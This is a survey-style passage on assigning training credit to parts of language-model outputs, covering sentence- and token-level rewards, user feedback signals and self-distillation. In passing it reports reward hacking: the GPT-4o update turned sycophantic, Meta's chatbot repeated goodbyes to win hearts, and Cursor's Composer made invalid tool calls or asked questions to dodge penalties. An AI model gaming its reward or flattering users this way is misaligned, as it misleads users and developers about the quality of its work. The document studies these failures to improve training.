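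In a cleaner comparison on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues kept the three section scores but summed them across the report, so that all sections shared one advantage. That model scored 34.16, compared with 35.61 when each section kept its own advantage. Giving each section its own advantage therefore seems to account for about 1.5 points on this model. When a different AI judge scored the reports, the lead of section-level training over whole-report training shrank from 2.2 points to 1.2, so part of the lead may be due to the use of Gemini as the judge.

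People judged only the finished reports. Three annotators ranked the reports for 100 questions without knowing which model had written each one. They ranked the report from section-level training above the one from whole-report training in 56% of comparisons, and above the untrained model's report in 60%. Since all three annotators judged the same 100 sets of reports, their 300 rankings aren't independent, and a 56% win rate on 100 pairs could easily be chance.

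### Checking claims and averaging the results

To catch false statements, a system can split an answer into claims and check each one against evidence. "De Lesseps's company dug the canal in ten years and opened it in 1896" contains a claim about who dug the canal, one about how long it took and one about the year it opened. Checking them separately identifies which claim is false.

Many methods combine the results of claim-level checks into one reward for the whole answer, which discards the information about which claims passed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one reward that rises with the number of supported claims and another that depends only on whether a checker finds any contradiction with the evidence. GRPO then gives every token in the answer the same advantage, including the tokens of claims that passed the check.

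Combining the results can also reward padding. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues re-ran, has a reward based mainly on S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73, and adding a true but irrelevant claim raises this to 0.75. In their tests, the reward rose with such filler. But 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, which was no higher than the share for the other methods that gave long answers, so the incentive hadn't visibly increased padding in their short training run.

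### Which sentences Mask-DPO leaves out

Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, keeps the location. It compares two answers with the DPO formula but adds up only some of their sentences:

M_w = sum of log [P(s) / P₀(s)] over the true sentences of the winner,

M_l = sum of log [P(s) / P₀(s)] over the false sentences of the loser,

loss = −log σ(β(M_w − M_l)).

P and P₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to sentence s. Suppose the winner has nine true sentences and one false one, and the loser has six true and four false. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the false sentence in the winner and lowers the probability of the six true ones in the loser, so it trains 7 of the 20 sentences in the wrong direction. Mask-DPO skips those 7 and trains on the other 13.

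An earlier section reported that masking raised the share of true sentences. The AI annotator's counts behind that result are more direct evidence of misassigned credit. Across the 177 test questions, the model trained with masks wrote 548 true sentences and 161 false ones, compared with 447 and 206 for the model trained without masks. This is the pattern one would expect if ordinary DPO had been suppressing true sentences along with false ones.

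Sentence labels didn't make up for badly constructed pairs. When the model had a reference document while writing the winner of each pair but not the loser, training lowered the share of true sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%.

### Down to the wrong words

A false sentence may contain only one wrong word. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BALTO* that unsupported tokens made up an average of 2.8% of a model's answers to financial questions. In their method, an AI judge finds the wrong words within each false claim, and each token in those words gets an advantage of −1. The tokens in supported claims share a positive total equal in size to the negative total, and all other tokens get zero. With two wrong tokens and 50 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.04.

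The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on the financial questions, scored by the same AI judge. "Information" is how much an answer kept of the content in the untrained model's answer.

| Training signal | Answers with no unsupported claim | Information | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct claims, one advantage per answer | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
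| BALTO, penalising the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| BALTO, without the reward for supported words | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| BALTO, with 20% of supported words mislabelled as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2% |

BALTO beat the averaged score, but all three altered versions of BALTO did worse than the averaged score. Locating errors evidently helps only if the location is precise and the penalties don't overwhelm the rest of the answer.

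Real checkers make the kind of mistake shown in the last row. When Li and colleagues had people check the judge on 90 examples, 81% of the claims it had called unsupported were in fact unsupported. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand to test a different checker. Where their two annotators agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Mapping such verdicts onto the text would penalise many true statements.

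### Well-placed credit for copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often whole-answer training rewards the wrong sentences. The models were trained with GRPO to answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported. Among the sentences whose probability changed, it rose for 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself. But it also rose for 72.0% of those copied from the passages and 58.8% of empty ones, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

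Scoring each sentence separately didn't fix this. In every test, models trained on sentence scores copied more than they had before training, because a copied sentence nearly always passes a check against its source. Pham and colleagues therefore give credit only to supported sentences that are neither copied nor empty, and compare each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question.

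They also tested a version that kept these rules but gave every sentence in an answer the same advantage. On Qwen3.5-9B, an AI judge that took no part in training rated an average share of 4.0% of the model's own sentences as unsupported with a shared advantage, and 2.9% with separate ones, though the shared version wrote slightly more supported sentences per answer. In a separate human check of Llama 3.1 8B, the full method lowered the share of unsupported sentences from 33.2% to 24.8%.

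In all four of these projects, an AI system supplied the training signal:

| Study | Judge in training | Judge for the main scores | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ranked finished reports |
| Gu and colleagues | AI sentence annotator | Same annotator, and FactScore | None in the comparisons above |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Same model | Checked the judge on 90 examples |
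| Pham and colleagues | MiniCheck, an AI fact-checker | Gemma 4 and a second fact-checker | Checked sentences and compared 75 pairs of answers for each comparison |

The results are therefore evidence about credit assignment, but they don't show whether a person who disliked a report would have objected to the same section or claim.

### Can reward models judge long responses?

The alternative to scoring parts is a reward model that scores whole responses accurately. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. The models had to pick the best of four responses, or the better of two in mathematics. The top score was 74.9%, from a reward model with only 3 billion parameters. The models tested date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

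AI judges also chose most of the responses that the benchmark counts as correct. GPT-4o scored the responses against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices, except in mathematics, where the known solution determined the correct response. When GPT-4o later picked the best response directly, it matched the benchmark only 60.9% of the time. The scores also don't show that length itself makes judging harder, because the top model also scored 74.9% on RewardBench 2, where responses are shorter.

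A test with planted errors better isolates the effects of length and position. Researchers inserted false or harmful statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and matching true or harmless statements at the same places in a second copy. GPT-4o generally became less accurate at choosing the sound copy as responses got longer, and was less accurate when the errors were in the middle. A conventional reward model handled length better but detected errors best near the end, whereas human annotators paid most attention to the beginning. The penalty for an error therefore depends partly on its position, which is an argument for giving a judge shorter passages.

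### Faults with no single location

Some faults, most clearly omissions, don't belong to any span, so Wu and colleagues scored completeness for the whole answer. Mask-DPO has no such score. On biographies, which weren't in its training data, it raised FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The score rose because incorrect facts fell faster, from 31.6 to 15.2. Sentence labels would not record the missing facts, but a reader who needed one of them would still be worse off.

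Excessive length is similar, since every sentence in an overlong report may be true and relevant. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost for each claim, with a reward of

Σ (z_k − ε),

where z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it isn't. If ε is 0.2, adding a claim pays off on average only if it has more than a 20% chance of being correct. This discourages strings of guesses, but a true and irrelevant claim still earns 0.8.

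Xu and colleagues largely didn't test for poor structure, because the model received an outline instead of planning one. If the outline omits an important topic, every section can still score 5 for adherence.

Their method partly accounts for contradictions through the coherence score. Removing that score lowered Qwen3-32B's overall result from 38.84 to 36.04 and also hurt readability. But the score only measures whether a section fits with the ones before it. If section 2 of a Suez report gives the canal's opening year as 1896 and section 5 correctly gives 1869, the judge may mark down section 5 and prefer a version that repeats the mistake. This was unlikely in training, where the earlier sections were reference text, but in use the model has to build on its own earlier sections, including their mistakes.

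A section's reward also doesn't reflect the problems it causes in later sections. If section 2 uses up the material that section 4 needs, only section 4 loses points. Xu and colleagues treat the scores of all other sections as interference. That is right for earlier sections, which the current section can't change, but the scores of later sections contain some information about the current section's effects.

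One compromise is to combine local and overall scores. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) did this for captions of scientific figures, whose parts share context, by averaging the advantage for each part's caption with the advantage for the full caption. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained on full-caption scores by 8.5 percentage points and one trained only on the scores of separate parts by 17.5. When the parts were unrelated photographs, local scores alone beat a shared average, and the gap was generally wider with more photographs. The right mixture therefore depends on how much the parts rely on each other, which can vary between sections of a report.

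## Thumbs ratings and follow-up messages from chatbot users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot much more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version, which took about a day.

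OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals with different weights, and that a GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

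Changing the weights given to different signals can reverse which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below an honest one on the primary signal and 1 point above it on thumbs ratings (these numbers are invented). If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs ratings 0.1, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.35 points lower than the honest one's, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.1 points higher.

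OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

### What a thumbs-up approves of

It is reasonable to infer that uncertainty about what the thumbs referred to contributed, although OpenAI did not blame it. A thumbs-up alone doesn't show whether the user approved of an answer's tone or its claims. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job and live off day trading, and the chatbot warmly replies that the plan is sound. The user clicks thumbs-up because the reply was kind, and training rewards both the kindness and the endorsement. A reward model could learn to distinguish the two if it saw enough kind replies that disagreed and enough curt ones that agreed, but a chatbot that usually pairs warmth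 with agreement produces few of either.

A simpler explanation is that users liked agreement, and training reinforced the quality they were responding to. OpenAI's remark that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and the enthusiasm of early users both fit this explanation at least as well. Controlled pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, differing only in tone or only in the verdict on the user's plan, could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. If users simply like agreement, more detailed ratings won't help much, and OpenAI needs other evidence about what serves users.

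Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot are a clearer case of credit going to the wrong feature. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a message from the chatbot would receive a heart. About one message in a thousand did, and the rest counted as negative examples. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave one to close a conversation on a good note. These users may have been rating the whole conversation, but the training data attached the heart to the last message.

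When Han and colleagues trained the chatbot partly on this reward, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, two extra goodbyes per hundred messages would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which users may well have liked.

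In an earlier test on ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. As with the robots that Tien and colleagues trained, good predictions about existing behaviour didn't show what a policy would do to raise its score.

### What people think the buttons are for

Users don't always agree on what they are rating when they use a feedback button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied this with the online marketplace eBay. They had 24 eBay employees assess existing feedback forms, then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Each user imagined a problem with one of the site's AI features and showed how they would report it.

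Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs below it referred to that item or to the whole feature. When a response combined text with recommended products, some thought the thumbs were for the products, some for the products and the text, and some for the whole feature. Two people who click the same button may therefore be rating different things, and analyzing the response cannot reveal what each person rated.

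Some participants who had a more serious problem to report, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the thumbs as only a vote. Thumbs ratings may therefore undercount the most serious problems.

Most participants welcomed a list of preset reasons, but a majority either thought they could choose only one or weren't sure. Some also thought a text box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was for problems missing from the list, rather than for details of the problem they had ticked. A user who ticks one reason may therefore have several complaints. Of the 32 products with feedback forms that Frik and colleagues inspected, nearly all had questions about bad experiences, but far fewer had questions about good ones, or the questions were less detailed. The forms therefore record even less about what users are praising than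 about what they are criticizing.

For responses with several parts, Frik and colleagues suggest a separate, labelled button for each part, or a form that lets users choose the part they mean. Some of the eBay employees worried that extra buttons would themselves confuse users. The sample was small and the problems were hypothetical, so the study can't show how common these misunderstandings are. The proposed labels would also identify only an image or a block of text, not a particular sentence.

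### Complaints in the next message

Thumbs ratings are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers using a chatbot rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Follow-up messages are much more common, and they can identify the problem. A user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" tells the chatbot what was missing and how to fix it.

However, many complaints never reach the chatbot. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to make private notes about a chatbot's responses during ordinary conversations. The notes contained about 1,000 expressions of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages people sent. Three leading AI models tried to infer the private reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. Their guesses scored an average of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (no overlap with the real reaction)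 to 5 (full overlap).

Jin and colleagues then had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory responses and used DPO to train a small model to prefer the rewrites. The small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 22.5% to 48.1% when the rewrites used private notes and to 43.6% when they used messages, after a correction for style. But the notes yielded more than twice as many complaints as the messages, so the difference doesn't show that each note was more informative than a message.

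*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. The study used logs from LMSYS, where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in exchange for their data. For each request that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the original response to take the complaint into account and also wrote a fresh answer based only on the request.

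A reward model then compared each rewrite with the fresh answer. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the rewrite 48% of the time when it was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. On WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%. The gap suggests that the rewrites responded to the complaints. For example, if a user asks for a history of the Suez Canal and then objects that it is too hard for a ten-year-old, a simpler history suits both messages but may look thin as an answer to the first alone. Even when the model was given the complaint, though, the rewrites did no better than the fresh answers.

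Training on the new responses gave mixed results. The table shows scores for two 7-billion-parameter models trained on WildChat requests. MT-Bench questions were written by researchers and average 92 tokens, while WildBench has real requests averaging about 500 tokens.

| Training responses | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
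| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Rewrites based on the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Rewrites gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. With LMSYS data, they also lowered both WildBench scores, but only Vicuna gained on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted data may help only with easier tasks. They also suggest that because WildBench requests state explicitly what the user wants, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

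The experiment's design may also have made the complaints look less useful. The rewriting model saw the old response, which usually came from a weaker chatbot, and could have kept some of its faults, while the fresh answer was written without it. The automatic search for complaints was also unreliable. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback. Liu and colleagues assumed that every complaint was about the latest response, although they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

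### What it is worth to know the mistake

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, avoided most of these difficulties by planting the mistakes themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic.

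Gemini also wrote three short complaints about each mistake, in the style of a hurried user. For the Suez history, they might be "it was 1869, not 1896", "I think the opening year is off" and "wrong". A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers with or without a complaint. Both revisions started from the same text, unlike the rewrites and fresh answers that Liu and colleagues compared. A stronger AI model, which knew the correct fix, checked whether the mistake was gone. These are the shares of mistakes repaired:

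| What the complaint gave | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| The problem | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| The fix | 80.8% | 95.6% |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model without a complaint and with the fix, but two of its tables agree on the figures above.)

The second row is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys when the user clicks it because of an error. The gain from the second row to the third is the closest available estimate of how much knowing the referent helps. It is about 6 percentage points for the small model and 3 for the large one. For the large model, that is 30% of the mistakes it still failed to correct when told only that the answer was wrong. The estimate may be low, because some complaints about "the problem" were as vague as "seems like a step is missing". The small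 model gained much more from the fix itself, another 15 points, presumably because it often couldn't work out the right answer even when it knew what was wrong.

The tests of the two weaker kinds of complaint used only 400 faulty answers each, and an appendix gives different figures for the large model on samples of that size: 81.7% without a complaint, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% with the problem stated. By those figures, stating the problem rather than just saying "wrong" adds 6 points for the large model too.

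Real complaints also helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from conversation logs, after an AI filter had removed more than half of the candidates as matters of personal taste or circumstance. The share of revisions that addressed the complaint rose from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. These figures are much rougher than those for planted mistakes, because the AI checker agreed only weakly with a human on real conversations (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted mistakes).

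All of these results are about revising an answer on the spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits from training but didn't test it.

### How a repaired answer loses the comparison

In most studies of feedback, researchers don't know in advance what the mistake was, so they ask an AI judge which of two responses is better overall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI judge. Complaints had helped the large model repair more of the planted mistakes, but the judge preferred the model's revisions made without a complaint in 37.8% of comparisons and those made with one in 27.2%, and the rest were ties.

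That isn't necessarily an error when both revisions fixed the mistake, so the researchers looked at the 205 cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed it. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of them, though it did better with the small model's revisions, at 80.8%. With real complaints, it chose the response that addressed the complaint in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

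Yet the same judge could usually spot the mistakes. When it compared each original answer with a faulty version that differed by a single edit, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. It failed or called a tie in about 1.5% of comparisons. Even if all of those had been among the 205 cases, it would have chosen the original in more than three-quarters of them.

The difference is that a revision changes many things at once. Suppose the repair adds f points to the judge's score, and the other changes favour the unrepaired answer by m points on average, with a standard deviation of s. If those differences follow a normal distribution, then

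P(judge chooses the repaired answer) = Φ((f − m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With f = 1, m = 0.75 and s = 2, the probability is 55%. If the two texts are identical apart from the repair, m and s are both zero and the judge always chooses the repaired answer. The repair is worth the same in both cases, but in the first the judge's verdict also covers new headings, added examples and a changed tone.

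Consistent with this, revisions made with a complaint contained more changes to facts, logic and completeness, and those made without one had relatively more changes of style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also started both versions from the same initial revision, then revised it again with or without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the revision made with the complaint repaired the answer, the judge chose the repaired answer 34.2% of the time.

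They emphasise another cause, which is that a model has trouble judging mistakes it can't fix without help. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the small model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the mistake. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the mistake itself without a complaint, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed one. The two causes can reinforce each other, since better formatting easily outweighs a mistake that the judge barely notices.

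This casts doubt on some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, because their reward model also compared whole responses. But it doesn't easily explain why training on complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, since GPT-4 judged both. GPT-4 would have to miss more repairs on WildBench's long, difficult questions, which is plausible but untested.

### Training on what users do

Some companies infer feedback from users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its Composer model on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing it again. In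 a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Whether a developer keeps an edit shows more precisely than a thumbs rating which part of the output the feedback applies to, because the edit is a particular piece of code. The reason for the developer's choice is still unclear, since a developer may delete a correct edit because the plan changed, or keep a flawed one without noticing the flaw.

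Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer exploited the system. Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

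In both exploits, the model avoided producing anything that could be penalized, and the reward counted the lack of a penalty as acceptable. Neither exploit came from confusion about which passage a user disliked. Unlike the rewards in those cases, Meta's reward model counted the absence of a heart as a negative. Users can stay silent because they are satisfied, indifferent or have nothing to react to, so any fixed interpretation of silence will sometimes be wrong.

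Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each exploit works like a bug report. They add that the reward must capture what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how important that condition is, because the users who tried it before release liked it.

They also expect feedback to become less frequent but "crisper" as agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That judgment may show more clearly whether the work succeeded, but the fault could be in more places. Two months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* said that the final reward on a very long task is a noisy guide to where the model went wrong, and described adding short written hints at the point of the mistake.

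## Training on written feedback about one mistake

A written complaint can identify what was wrong with a response, but a training algorithm needs a number for every token. In 2026 several research groups began to get those numbers by having the model itself reread the response along with the feedback.

### Rereading with the complaint in view

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message that a user sends after receiving a response. The model computes the probability of every token in the response twice. The first time it has only the original prompt. The second time the prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The difference is the token's advantage:

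advantage of token t = log π(token t | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token t | prompt, earlier tokens).

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, and the complaint lowers this to 0.15. The comma's advantage is log(0.15 / 0.60) = −1.39, so training makes the comma less likely without anyone having to mark it. If "YES" itself rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its advantage is +0.05.

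On average, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) makes the same updates as training the model to match the predictions it makes when it can see the complaint. A token that starts with a probability of 0.60 can gain at most log(1 / 0.60) = 0.51 but can lose any amount, so tokens the model was already confident about get little credit from praise.

In the second reading, the complaint comes before the response, so at each token the model has the complaint and the text so far, but not the text that follows. That is enough for it to use a complaint such as "it was 1869, not 1896". A complaint that the third example doesn't work is harder to use, because the model has to recognise the third example when it gets there. If the complaint is only "wrong", the model has nothing to look for.

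### What 14,000 conversations added

The main training set was 14,000 real conversations, with about 50,000 responses that were followed by a user message. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as requests for corrections. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so in this experiment the models being trained reread another model's text instead of their own.

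The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard are mathematics and coding tasks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
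| Olmo3-7B, imitation-trained | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO-trained | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the changes are small gains, but the 4-billion-parameter model, which improved most on AlpacaEval, lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, or 13% of its score. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. That could explain the loss, but not why the model gained the most on AlpacaEval. A change of style that AlpacaEval's judge rated higher, but that didn't help on hard prompts, would fit both results.

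Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying them. Filtering the conversations also mattered. With 14,000 random conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and lost 0.6 on hard prompts. Neither comparison tests whether the advantages were on the right tokens. Testing that would require a run that spread each response's total advantage evenly over its tokens.

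The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. A simulated user wanted short, casual summaries, and after 50 interactions an AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. This speed is also a risk, because the method penalises whatever the model would no longer write after reading the user's message. If a user wrongly insists that the Suez Canal opened in 1896 and the model defers, the method penalises the correct year. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

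### A hint at the faulty turn

The model has less to infer if someone else chooses which part of the output the feedback is about. Cursor did this with the written hints it used to train Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. In a long agent session, one failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward.

Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor adds a short reminder to the context at that turn, listing the available tools. With the reminder in context, the model assigns less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. Training then moves the model's predictions without the reminder towards its predictions with the reminder, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole session.

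The position of the hint narrows the referent to one turn, and its wording narrows it further. A call to a missing tool is easy to locate because the software returns an error at that turn. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and communication, where no error message shows which turn contains the mistake, and its post doesn't explain how the company chose those turns.

The post also includes no comparison with a model trained in the same way but without the hints. Composer 2.5 differed from its predecessor in several other ways, including training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so its overall improvement doesn't show how much the hints helped.

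### Critiques tied to spans

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks which parts of a response the feedback refers to before training the policy. GPT-4o first writes a critique of the response, then quotes the spans it judges good or poor based on that critique. Tokens in good spans get +1, tokens in poor spans get −1 and all others get 0. A smaller model learns to produce both the critique and the spans, and PPO then trains the policy on the token rewards from that model's spans.

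They compared several versions on summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a summary written by a person.

| Training signal | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries only | 0.195 |
| One score per summary | 0.262 |
| Labels on about 70% of tokens | 0.196 |
| Spans, with more weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Spans, with more weight on the first tokens | 0.253 |
| Spans marked without a critique | 0.275 |
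| Spans from human feedback | 0.286 |
| Spans marked after a critique | 0.291 |

Wang and colleagues got the best result when the labelled spans covered about 30% of the tokens. When 70% were labelled, the model performed about as well as it had after imitation training. The denser labels fell mainly on verbs and function words, which added noise, so more detailed feedback was worse than a single score when most of the detail was irrelevant. But changing only the weights within the spans also made the result worse than with a single score, so this kind of training is evidently sensitive to small choices.

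The critique mattered more on other tasks. In tests of code generation, the average pass rate was 66.1% when GPT-4o had written a critique before marking spans, 59.2% when it hadn't, and 62.5% with one score per response. Writing the critique first seems to have helped GPT-4o choose which spans to mark.

On code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the smaller model marked as bad, and the smaller model found 71% of GPT-4o's bad tokens. On open-ended questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. Yet when three people checked 100 examples from each dataset, they accepted 94% of the annotations on code and 82% on open-ended questions. This fits CH-Wang and colleagues' suggestion that people may accept highlights they wouldn't have made themselves, and it makes approval a weak test of whether a span is what a particular reader objected to.

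### How often the model finds the right place

Kleine Buening and colleagues show SDPO's token advantages for 24 short exchanges. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get large penalties. When the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the advantages are close to zero throughout. These illustrations are encouraging, but they don't give a success rate.

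The closest thing to a success rate comes from a method for training on several rewards at once. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, start from the fact that a program which checks one requirement usually reads only a small part of the response. Their method, MRTPO, has the model reread its response with and without the information behind one reward, such as one instruction in the prompt or the error message from a database. It then measures how much the predictions change at each token. Unlike SDPO, it doesn't use the rereading to decide whether a token was good or bad. The reward decides that, and the rereading decides only where the credit or blame goes:

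weight of token t = 0.5 + 0.5 × (change at token t / average change over the response).

Programs checked whether each response followed its instructions, so the researchers knew which part of the response counted. They reread 192 responses from each of two models. The table shows the checked part's share of the total change, then its share of the tokens.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
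| End with a given phrase | 39.6% on 4.4% of tokens | 41.4% on 4.0% |
| Include a title | 24.5% on 3.2% | 25.0% on 3.3% |
| Include a keyword | 8.6% on 2.7% | 10.2% on 3.1% |
| All instructions that the response followed | 27.6% on 10.1% | 33.0% on 11.7% |
| All instructions that it broke | 17.7% on 9.5% | 7.4% on 1.4% |

The model does far better than chance, but roughly 70% of the change falls outside the relevant part, even when the response followed the instruction. With the weights above, the required end phrase would get about 22% of its reward's advantage, compared with 4.4% under an even split.

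The shares are lower for broken instructions, partly because the required text is missing. For instance, if a response lacks the required quotation marks, the predictions change at its first token, where the opening mark should be. Rereading can therefore locate an omission, which highlighting can't do.

Even rough placement improved accuracy. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO answered 73.2% of test questions correctly, compared with 71.6% when each reward's advantage was the same for every token. When Zhai and colleagues kept the weights but shuffled their positions within each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on the positions. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%. The extra rereading made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

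These instructions are a favourable case because each one states exactly what the program will check, whereas a user's complaint is often vaguer. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, one of the models trained with SDPO, often failed to repair the planted mistakes even when a complaint described the problem. SDPO may locate more mistakes than the model can repair, because lowering the probability of a wrong word takes less knowledge than supplying the right one. But a complaint that the model can't interpret won't produce useful advantages.

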